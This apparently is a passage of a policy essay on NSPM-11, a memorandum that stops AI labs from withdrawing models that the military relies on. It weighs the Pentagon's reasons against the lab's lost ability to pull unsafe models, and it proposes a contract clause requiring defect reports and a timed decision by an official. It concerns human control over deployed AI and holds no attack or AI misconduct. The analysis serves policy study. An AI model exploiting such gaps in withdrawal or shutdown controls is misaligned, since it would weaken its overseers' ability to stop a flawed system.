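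Claude Gov already worked this way before NSPM-11. The memorandum extends the arrangement to every supplier of AI that troops depend on, including labs that run models on their own computers and could otherwise switch them off. A lab that promises in its safety framework to withdraw an unsafe model may therefore no longer be able to do so for one of its most important customers.

The Pentagon has a good reason for the rule. If a lab withdrew a model during a battle, soldiers who relied on it could die, and an enemy who broke into the lab could withdraw the model deliberately. The memorandum still allows a company to repair or otherwise change a model with the government's approval. The military may also be better able than the lab to judge whether a flawed tool is more dangerous than no tool.

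But the official who makes that decision may be in the middle of a war and have no substitute for the model ready. If the model runs an autonomous weapon, the directive requires a way to switch its functions off and a way to detect failures after fielding. If the model only proposes targets, and the Pentagon classes it as a planning tool, the directive requires neither.

The lab's one remaining strong form of control is to refuse to deliver the model. That makes the release gate more important, but the gate doesn't test how well a model chooses targets. Refusing also has limits. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

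A contract could restore some of the lost protection without letting the lab shut the model off. It could require the lab to report serious defects immediately and a named official to decide within, say, 72 hours whether to keep using the model, recording the reasons. NSPM-11 neither requires nor forbids such a clause.
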